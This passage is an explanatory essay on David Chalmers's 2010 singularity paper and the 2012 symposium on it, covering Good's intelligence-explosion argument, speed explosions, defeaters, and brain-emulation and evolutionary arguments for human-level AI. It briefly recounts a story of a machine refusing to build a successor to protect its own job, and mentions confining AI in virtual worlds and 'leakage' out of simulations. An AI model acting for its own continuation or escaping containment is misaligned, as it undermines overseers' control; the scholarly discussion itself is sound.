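# David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity and the Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium on it

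## What are the paper and the symposium, and what did Chalmers take from I. J. Good?

David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) is a long journal article about what would follow if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. On one view, those machines would design still more intelligent machines, which would do the same, and intelligence would soon far exceed the human level. This is usually called an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". Chalmers set out the reasoning behind it as a numbered argument, asked how people could steer the outcome, and discussed whether a human mind could survive a move to a computer. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the article and, in 2012, a symposium on it consisting of 26 commentaries and a reply from Chalmers.

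Chalmers is a philosopher of mind who was at the Australian National University in 2010. He became known in the 1990s for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why the physical workings of a brain come with any felt experience. He claimed no originality for the main themes of the singularity paper. In a footnote, he wrote that others had discussed them many times, mostly outside universities, and that he wanted to analyze them philosophically and bring them to philosophers and scientists. He credited the basic argument to the statistician Irving John Good.

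### Good's paragraph

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. According to Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had already described the same mechanism in 1959. Most of the 1965 monograph is about how a brain or an artificial neural network could store and recall meanings. Chalmers quotes one short paragraph from it.

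Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then points out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He mostly leaves the reader to infer that those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

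"Unquestionably" is a strong word for a two-sentence argument. Good has shown only what the machine *could* do when he moves on to what *would* happen. He was also certain only that the explosion would follow once the machine existed. He was more guarded about whether anyone would build it, and thought this "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

Chalmers spells out why the process repeats. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers also states the condition that Good skipped, saying the sequence will come about "if every machine in turn does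 what it is capable of". Wars, accidents or a decision to stop could therefore prevent it. The reasoning doesn't establish the size of each step. Improvements can continue forever without adding up to much if they shrink fast enough, and Chalmers needs a further premise to rule that out.

Good briefly addressed two objections. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because having children is an easier way to get a human brain. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then for double the cost it could quite probably be made ultraintelligent. Chalmers uses a separate premise for the step from human-level intelligence to something beyond it, while Good bases that step on this remark about cost. Good also recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design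 a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought such a refusal would not be fatal to his argument, because the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Chalmers's quotation from Good ends with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic, and wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Omitting Good's condition changes the tone of the passage more than it changes Chalmers's argument, since he devotes the whole second part of his article to control.

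Chalmers took the recursive mechanism from Good. He dropped Good's date, certainty, and guesses about engineering (a vast and highly parallel neural network, perhaps with miniature radio transmitters for connections).

### The speed explosion

Chalmers distinguishes Good's mechanism from the "speed explosion", which people often confuse with it and which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Computers get faster at a regular rate. If computers of human-level intelligence take over computer design, each faster generation also designs faster, so each design cycle is shorter than the one before.

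Solomonoff (1985), in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, worked with two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, the community grows by whatever researchers the money buys, and the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community fixed at its human size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Putting the equations together gives

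dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, *c* grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity in a finite time. If yearly spending is a tenth of what it would cost, at starting prices, to match the human community (*R* = 0.1), this takes about 11 years.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because he thought infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. His equations also describe the number of researchers more than the speed of any one of them. Chalmers notes in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses this growth in numbers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion".

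Chalmers takes his short version of the argument from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky announced the essay in November 1996 as "Staring Into The Singularity" (Chalmers writes "Staring at"). Two days earlier, he had argued the point on a mailing list with Robin Hanson, who later became an economist and one of the 2012 commentators. Hanson objected that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that extra intelligence was not needed. He argued that if computing power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years of work at the machine's own pace, it goes to infinity four years after the machine researchers reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996) began his reply the next day by saying that computer power "does not equal smartness."

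That is the distinction Chalmers draws. He stipulates that a gain in speed with nothing else changed does not count as a gain in intelligence, and that either explosion could happen without the other. He then combines them in an example. Suppose a machine already beyond human level needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and suppose every successor can do the same. The first cycle takes two years by the calendar. The next machine thinks twice as fast, so its two subjective years pass in one calendar year, and the machine after that needs six months. The total is

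2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

Infinitely many generations fit inside those four years.

| Design cycle | Calendar time it takes | Years elapsed at its end | Speed of the new machine | Intelligence of the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2× | 1.10× |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 | 4× | 1.21× |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 | 8× | 1.33× |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16× | 1.46× |
| 10 | about 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024× | 2.59× |

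The dramatic result of this calculation comes mostly from the doubling of speed. Without it, every cycle lasts two years, and ten cycles take twenty years to produce the same 2.59-fold gain in intelligence. This is steady compound growth, which never becomes infinite. The calculation also assumes that each cycle raises intelligence by 10% and that this rate stays the same forever.

Chalmers does not think the sum describes anything that could literally happen. Relativity and quantum mechanics forbid unlimited growth in speed, and so does a finite supply of energy even in classical physics. He claims only that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time before reaching those limits.

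### What "singularity" means, and the three levels of AI

Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in an opinion piece in 1983. His 1993 essay and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity is Near*, made it popular, and by 2010 people used it for several different things. Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In a loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Vinge's picture of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" fits this sense. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, as they do at the end of the four years. Chalmers regards a moderate sense, between these two, as the core one. In this sense, it means an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion and whether or not anything becomes infinite.

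Chalmers uses the word only in this core sense. This makes his thesis easier to defend, because showing that chips will stop getting faster, or that nothing physical can be infinite, would not refute it. But the core sense seems to leave out part of what drew him to the subject. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) recalls that he was first fascinated by the idea of all human history converging on a single point, and that he was a little disappointed to see this idea recede in later discussions.

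To state the argument he defines three levels:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence of human level or greater, at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The premises of Chalmers's argument lead up through these levels one at a time. Good had only one level, the ultraintelligent machine, which had to "far surpass" every human from the start. Chalmers lets the process begin with a machine that is merely more intelligent than the cleverest person.

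These definitions assume that one can compare the intelligence of very different systems. A ranking would be enough for the lower two levels, but the mouse comparison requires more, because "as far beyond" compares distances. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and he later considers how the argument might work without one. The mouse is only an illustration, and the symposium's editor, Uziel Awret (2012), uses ants instead in his *Introduction*.

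### From a student idea to a symposium

Chalmers dates his interest in the intelligence explosion to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt as if he had thought of the idea himself. He now thinks others had probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which discusses it. In 1996 he argued that an intelligence explosion was possible on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. He first met the term "singularity" in 1997 on Yudkowsky's website, where he also first saw the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion combined.

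An invitation to the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute held in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009, pushed Chalmers to work the ideas out. KurzweilAI (2009) announced him as a headline speaker alongside Kurzweil. The argument already had its later shape. A blog post of 4 October about the talk, *David Chalmers* (2009), lists the steps from AI to AI+ to AI++ and his advice to keep AI experiments inside closed simulated worlds. The blogger found it all very plausible except the assumption that anyone could build an AI+, since human-level intelligence might be the highest possible.

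Chalmers put a written version online in the spring of 2010. In the announcement, which the blog *Integral Options* (2010) reposted, he called himself "still an amateur on these topics" and asked for feedback. He said he had largely avoided writing about personal identity until then because it confused him too much. He was also giving talks based on the paper, including one at Oxford on 10 May that the Oxford Martin School (2010) listed under the same title.

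The talk that led to the symposium was in Tucson, Arizona, at that year's Toward a Science of Consciousness conference. Awret recalls that he and Chalmers discussed it at one of the conference's "end of consciousness" parties and agreed that it would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The plan was to invite commentaries from several disciplines and have Chalmers answer them. The article came out first, in volume 17 of the journal (2010), where it takes up 59 pages. Awret, as guest editor, then received enough invited and submitted pieces to fill two issues of volume 19 (2012). Numbers 1–2 carried thirteen of the commentaries, and numbers 7–8 carried the other thirteen and the reply. Not all of the 26 are about Chalmers's argument. Some engage with the article in detail and others take the subject off in directions of their own, and he concentrated on answering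 the first kind. In 2016 the publisher Imprint Academic combined the two issues in a book under Awret's editorship, *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us (and Would We Want It To)?*

### How the article is laid out

Chalmers's paper, which the commentators call the target article, opens with the argument for a singularity. He states the premises, gives reasons for each, and considers what might prevent the outcome even if the premises are true.

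He then asks how people should design AI to make a good result more likely if there might be a singularity, which he calls negotiating the singularity. He looks at constraints on the machines' values, and then at external constraints, chiefly the proposal to confine an AI to a virtual world it cannot escape.

The remaining part is about what place humans could have in a world with superintelligent machines. Chalmers mostly discusses uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer, either by scanning the brain and copying it or by replacing it piece by piece. He asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person.

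## How did Chalmers turn Good's paragraph into an argument with premises?

Chalmers first gives the argument in its shortest form:

1. There will be AI+.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
3. Therefore, there will be AI++.

The second premise is Good's intelligence explosion. His reasoning does nothing for the first premise, because it starts from a machine that already exists. Chalmers therefore breaks the first premise into two steps, human-level AI and the move beyond it. He also adds qualifications about timing and about what might get in the way:

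1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

He calls the three premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, and argues for each separately.

Without the qualifications, the argument has the form "A; if A, then B; if B, then C; so C". This is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It stays valid with the qualifications as long as the conclusion carries all of them. Let N stand for "no defeaters occur at any stage". The premises are then

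N → A

(N and A) → B

(N and B) → C

and together they give N → C. In words, superintelligence will come if nothing stops it at any of the three stages.

### What the qualifications mean

Chalmers thinks the exact times matter little, but he stipulates rough, deliberately cautious values. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, so it also means within centuries, but allows an extra century or so. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the two later steps, and notes that some people would say days for the last one.

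Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He bases this on a principle, given in a footnote, that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater therefore either takes away the motivation or makes the circumstances unfavourable. This supplies the step missing from Good's paragraph between what a machine *could* do and what *would* happen.

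Chalmers could have defined a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity. His conclusion would then have been that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. On the definition he chose, an inability to build more intelligent systems is not a defeater. If people or machines try hard in good conditions and still fail, one of the premises is false. Some invented cases show where the line falls:

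| What happens | Is it a defeater? | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war destroys the industry that makes computers | Yes | None |
| Governments ban the research and enforce the ban | Yes | None |
| The first AI+ prefers not to build a successor | Yes | None |
| People try for many centuries, in good conditions, and never reach human-level AI | No | The equivalence premise is false |
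| AI arrives, but nothing can be more intelligent than the cleverest human | No | The extension premise is false |
| Each new AI+ improves on the last by less, and progress stalls just above the human level | No | The amplification premise is false |
| Energy or money runs short | Unclear | Depends on how one describes the shortage |

Chalmers admits that the last kind of case is blurry, because one can treat a shortage of resources either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters to anyone testing the argument. Suppose that AI+ exists in 2300 and that each further generation needs a hundred times as much energy as the one before, so nobody ever builds AI++. A defender can call this an energy shortage and keep all three premises, while a critic can call it a failure of the amplification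 premise. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers lists resource limitations among the defeaters without repeating the caveat, which favours the defender.

### What changed from Good's version

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Chalmers claims only that it will follow absent defeaters. His claim is easier to defend because Good's reasoning does not rule out defeaters such as a war or a ban. But the conclusion is no longer a forecast, because the probability of superintelligence also depends on how probable the defeaters are, and Chalmers does not think considerations internal to AI can settle that.

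Chalmers also gave up Good's date of 2000. Among the later forecasts he lists, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted the methods behind some of these. Yudkowsky had extrapolated hardware trends (in an essay he had since marked "obsolete"), but Chalmers thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil relied on estimates of when people could copy the workings of a whole brain, and Chalmers's sense was that most neuroscientists found these too optimistic. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades (before about 2040), but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

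The argument doesn't depend on those personal estimates. The first premise allows for AI "within centuries", so it could still be true after many more failed predictions. When the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected in the symposium that existing AI shows how far off the human level is, Chalmers could answer that this casts doubt on claims about years, and perhaps decades, but little on a claim about centuries. The drawback is that nobody who read the article in 2010 will live long enough to see the first premise fail. The other two premises are easier to test because they allow only decades after AI arrives.

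Chalmers thought the subject was worth working on now even if a singularity was a long way off. In his view, even a 1% chance of one in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

Chalmers replaced Good's single step with three premises, so a critic can accept human-level AI but deny that it leads any further, or accept AI+ but deny the explosion. He wrote that he wanted anyone who rejects the singularity to have to say clearly which premise they reject, and he judged that this had partly worked. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators. Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky addressed his arguments in detail, while the other four expressed doubts without really engaging with them.

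The extra steps also make it easier to see how doubts accumulate. Someone who gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the conclusion only about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and less after allowing for defeaters. So the longer argument may well leave a careful reader less confident than Good's two sentences did.

### Intelligence as behaviour

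The last change concerns what counts as intelligence. Two philosophers had given well-known reasons to doubt that a machine that behaves intelligently must be intelligent. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. The answers look fluent to readers outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and looks up what to say next. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block denied that it would be intelligent.

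Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but his argument does not depend on that. For the purposes of the argument, he stipulates that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, and that behaviour means a system's physical outputs. Searle and Block can then accept every premise. Chalmers thinks the conclusion still matters because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs, such as working designs for new weapons, would transform the world whether or not the systems were conscious or truly intelligent.

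Good's wording was already close to this, since he defined his machine by the activities in which it surpasses people. But he spent most of his monograph on how a machine could represent meaning, which suggests he expected his machine to understand things.

Because of this change, the conclusion does not settle whether superintelligent systems would have minds. People who hope to become such systems will care most about that question, and Chalmers has to argue for his answer separately in the last part of the article. In his reply, Chalmers said that the argument would also work if one equated intelligence with understanding. That seems too quick an answer to Searle, who could then reject the equivalence premise again because he thinks a machine could reproduce everything a brain does and still understand nothing.

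A behavioural standard also leaves open which behaviour to measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. This is a good answer, but it does not help anyone decide whether a given machine is as far beyond a human as a human is beyond a mouse.

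### Is the conclusion too weak to matter?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and thought its qualifications made it empty. In an account posted by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he complained that without an analysis of the defeaters the argument amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". He reported that Chalmers had defined a defeater as pretty much anything humans or nature could do to obstruct the development of AI. Pigliucci would be right under that definition, but the published one is narrower, so a premise can still be false in the three ways listed in the table.

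In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) accepted the conclusion and agreed that civilization should expect vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he thought this followed from simply extending historical trends. In his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, he described the commentary as mostly a complaint that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known".

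One of Hanson's trends is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores in rich countries by an average of three points a decade for roughly a century. The other is the growth of civilization as a whole. He estimated that the human population doubled about every hundred thousand years among foragers and about every thousand years among farmers, while the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century of industry. After another speed-up of similar size, the economy might double every few months. Hanson thought such an era should begin within a century or so, if it comes at all.

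Hanson also thought Chalmers was wrong to measure the intelligence of isolated individuals, which matters much less for curing diseases and ending poverty than what a whole civilization can do. For many mental tasks, he argued, people today are collectively as far beyond their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse. On this view, history has already produced one increase of the size that Chalmers calls superintelligence.

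Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit in the conclusion. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would bring people to the level of AI+ at best. The average person would then score 190 on today's scale. If scores follow the usual bell curve that far out, about one person in a billion reaches 190 now. The average person in 300 years would therefore match the few highest scorers alive today, but would not surpass them by as much as they surpass mice.

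As for civilization as a whole, Chalmers pointed out that Hanson's own example took a hundred thousand years. He said Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up needed to fit a similar increase into a few centuries. This is a little unfair, because Hanson meant the succession of growth eras as that argument. But it rests on only two earlier transitions, and it concerns populations and economies. Hanson did not explain why IQ scores should also start rising faster.

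It is also hard to see how an economy could double every few months unless machines did most of the thinking in it. Hanson expected machines to improve faster than human biology, so his default future probably includes the kind of AI that Chalmers argues for, and their disagreement is about whether anyone needs a special argument to expect it.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the opposite complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to the growth that defenders of the hypothesis assume after that. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Chalmers does not fix the size of the gap between a human and a mouse, though he uses a factor of 100 as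 an example. At 2% a year, even a hundredfold increase would take about 230 years.

So "soon after" is a demanding condition. Hanson in effect drops it, which leaves a claim that slow and familiar kinds of growth might satisfy. The amplification premise includes the condition and so implies growth far faster than anything in the history of human intelligence, which keeps the conclusion from being empty, whatever the evidence for it. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that should get little credence without correspondingly strong evidence.

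### Prinz's predictable catastrophe

The philosopher Jesse Prinz attacked the other qualification. Starting from the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation, he argued that a defeater is predictable, not merely possible. If singularities are likely, he reasoned, superintelligent beings will exist and create simulated worlds. Simulated people will then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would not want us to produce a superintelligence that could threaten them, so they are likely to destroy us before we reach AI++.

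If Prinz is right, all three of Chalmers's premises can still be true. His conclusion, "Absent defeaters, there will be AI++", would be correct, but we couldn't use it to predict our own future. Prinz has to assume that some civilization got through its singularity, since otherwise there would be no superintelligent creators. Awret summarizes Prinz's position as a dilemma in which either we are already uploads and the singularity has happened, or we are not and it never will. Prinz thought that in both cases we were doomed and had nothing to worry about.

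The idea about simulations comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose conclusion is more cautious. According to Harris in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humans are very likely to die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%, and Chalmers suggested roughly 25% in 2022. On Chalmers's figure, the chance of a catastrophe caused by hostile creators is at most 25%, although someone who thinks singularities are likely should perhaps use a higher figure.

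Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but thought Prinz's use of it was flawed. He suggested that the great majority of simulations will probably run unobserved. Scientists already leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics at the end, and superintelligent beings might do the same with millions of universes at once. The main danger to the creators is leakage, in which something inside a simulation finds a way to affect the world outside. Chalmers thought this danger was greatest when someone is watching, and that the creators might well find ways to make unobserved simulations fairly safe, which would leave them little reason to shut us down.

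This shows that Prinz's catastrophe does not follow automatically, but that conclusion depends heavily on the guess that most simulations run unobserved. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin, Denkenberger and colleagues asked which kind of simulation humanity most probably lives in and how that affects the risk of termination. One of the likely kinds they list is a simulation of the origin of the first human-level AI. Creators who ran a world to study that event would presumably be watching when it happened.

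Prinz also gave less exotic reasons to expect a catastrophe, such as disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That conclusion is consistent with what he set out to show, but Prinz could accept the whole argument and still expect no singularity.

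## Do brain emulation and evolution show that human-level AI will come?

Pigliucci also complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that in the talk he heard, Chalmers stated his premises without giving a reason for any of them. In the published article, Chalmers does give reasons, including two arguments for the equivalence premise, the claim that people will create human-level AI within centuries if nothing stops them. One argument starts from the possibility of copying the workings of the brain, and the other from the fact that evolution has already produced human intelligence.

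### The emulation argument

By "emulation" Chalmers means a close simulation, one that imitates the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He follows the usage of a 2008 study of whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
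3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He supports the second premise with two claims: people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and they can emulate any machine by doing so. He adds that biologists are able to understand and simulate more and more of the body, with no apparent limit. The third premise follows almost by definition from his behavioural standard of intelligence.

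The argument does not require anyone to understand intelligence, because engineers with a good enough map of a brain and a good enough model of a neuron could copy the brain without knowing why it works. Aleksander had objected that people would need complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology to design a system of greater than human intelligence. Chalmers replied in 2012 that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI with little theory, and that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation. He also said that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

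Emulation alone only partly answers Aleksander's objection, which was about going beyond the human level, because a copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The point about machine learning is stronger, and engineers have since supported it by training very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly.

### Is the brain a computer?

Critics of AI had long argued that human thought is beyond any computer. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas based his case on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove some true statements. Lucas thought that people can see that such statements are true, so they must be more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by applying rules to symbols.

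Chalmers believes that all these objections fail. He had already argued in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a commentary on Penrose, that Penrose's use of Gödel fails. His main answer in the singularity article is that nothing in his argument requires an AI to be a classical computer program, or to compute at all. Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Dreyfus allows that it may be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols, as an artificial neural network does. If either is right, people could still build artificial systems that use the same processes.

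This is a good answer to Dreyfus, and a better one now than in 2010, because neural networks have become the main kind of AI. It also works against Penrose, but engineers would first have to find the quantum processes and learn to build with them, which might take much longer than simulating a brain on ordinary computers. If Lucas is right that a mind is more than any machine, the first premise is false and the answer fails. Against him, Chalmers has to rely on his view that the argument from Gödel fails. He made the same two points against Bringsjord, who brought the theory of computation into the symposium.

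Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that the brain is not purely mechanical, because something nonphysical acts on it. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. But to block the argument, a dualist must also hold that the nonphysical part changes what people do and that nobody could emulate or create it. He found little evidence for such a strong view, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

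The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected the first two premises. According to Awret, she held that the brain is non-computational, and that replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts is coherent as an idea but meaningless in practice. She also thought consciousness was crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. On understanding, Chalmers replied that his argument still works if intelligence means understanding, since the possibility of emulation is also a reason to expect machines that understand.

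The rest of Greenfield's case is no stronger against this argument. If the brain is mechanical but non-computational, her position is the same as Penrose's. Her doubt about replacing neurons matters to people who hope to move into a computer, but emulating a brain doesn't require replacing anyone's neurons. Her best point is about consciousness. If a system without consciousness would make worse decisions, the lack would show in its behaviour, and so even in Chalmers's behavioural test. But she would still have to show that an emulation would lack consciousness.

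### Bodies, culture and complexity

An isolated brain may be the wrong thing to copy. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world through senses and movement. He concluded that a superhuman intelligence could arise only as a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain". Awret reports that Heylighen also thought nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed that what a piece of information means depends on its context. Chalmers read him as worried that AI would leave out culture.

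Chalmers gave both the same reply. If a body and a culture are essential, people can supply them by putting the AI in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. They could also emulate the surroundings along with the brain, though he admitted that this might take more resources. Heylighen had suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off, but his only reason was that values need a rich environment, which doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

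Recent language models are some evidence on this dispute. They learned to reason, write and program largely from text, without a body, which counts against the view that intelligence must grow out of movement and sensation. Their training fits Nunn's concern better, because the text is a record of human culture, so the designers built culture in by training on it, much as Chalmers said they could.

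The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky attacked the second premise more directly. On Awret's account, he denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers took him to be saying that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long, and answered with a rough timetable:

- By the end of this century, people will more than likely be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way these change very well.
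- Another century should be enough for any remaining structure inside neurons, and for features of the brain's overall layout that affect intelligent behaviour.
- A third century would cover the body and its environment.

Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was a little sceptical of that, and he called his own figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". They are guesses, but Plotnitsky would need a reason to think that three centuries is too short, and complexity by itself is not one. Chalmers does not need arbitrarily close simulation either, although he appeals to it. An emulation that drifts away from what the original person would have done next can still be as intelligent as that person. (Whether that person would survive as the emulation is a separate matter.)

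### The evolutionary argument

The second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers reasons that if evolution could produce intelligence without any intelligence or foresight to guide it, people who can plan should in principle be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued this way since 1976, and compared artificial intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

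Someone might object that evolution had supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, and anyone who believes in such help or luck must deny the first. The change makes the argument clearer but does not show that luck played only a small part.

In a 1990 experiment in artificial evolution, which he describes on *papers on AI and computation*, Chalmers started with a population of simulated organisms that could not learn. Each organism's genome set how the connections in its neural network would change during its life, and he selected organisms for how well they learned various tasks. Over many generations they evolved sophisticated ways of learning, sometimes including the delta rule, a standard method that adjusts each connection in proportion to the network's error.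 The experiment showed that selection can find a learning method that people had already invented, a much smaller achievement than producing human intelligence.

Plotnitsky's worry about complexity is harder to answer for the evolution argument, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than one brain. Chalmers replied that we don't have to replay that whole history, since any similar process that produces an intelligent system would do, even if it took a very different route. He had no decisive argument that such a process could be simple enough, but said he would be surprised if it could not.

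### How much computing would evolution take?

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Singularity Institute researcher Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined the evolutionary argument much more closely than Chalmers had. They pointed out that the argument has two possible interpretations.

In one version, engineers rerun evolution. They use genetic algorithms, programs that vary a population of candidates and keep the best, on computers fast enough to match natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed by counting neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they allowed ten times as many to cover other animals. They supposed that a computer had to simulate all 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution and finish within a year. They put the required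 speed at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the neuron model was.

The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had recently been gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, so a century at that pace adds about fifteen zeros and reaches 10³¹, just the bottom of the range. Even that is probably too generous. The cheapest neuron model they mention takes about one operation a second, which gives

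10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ (a billion years in one year) × 1 = 10³⁴

and leaves the computer short by a factor of a thousand after a hundred years.

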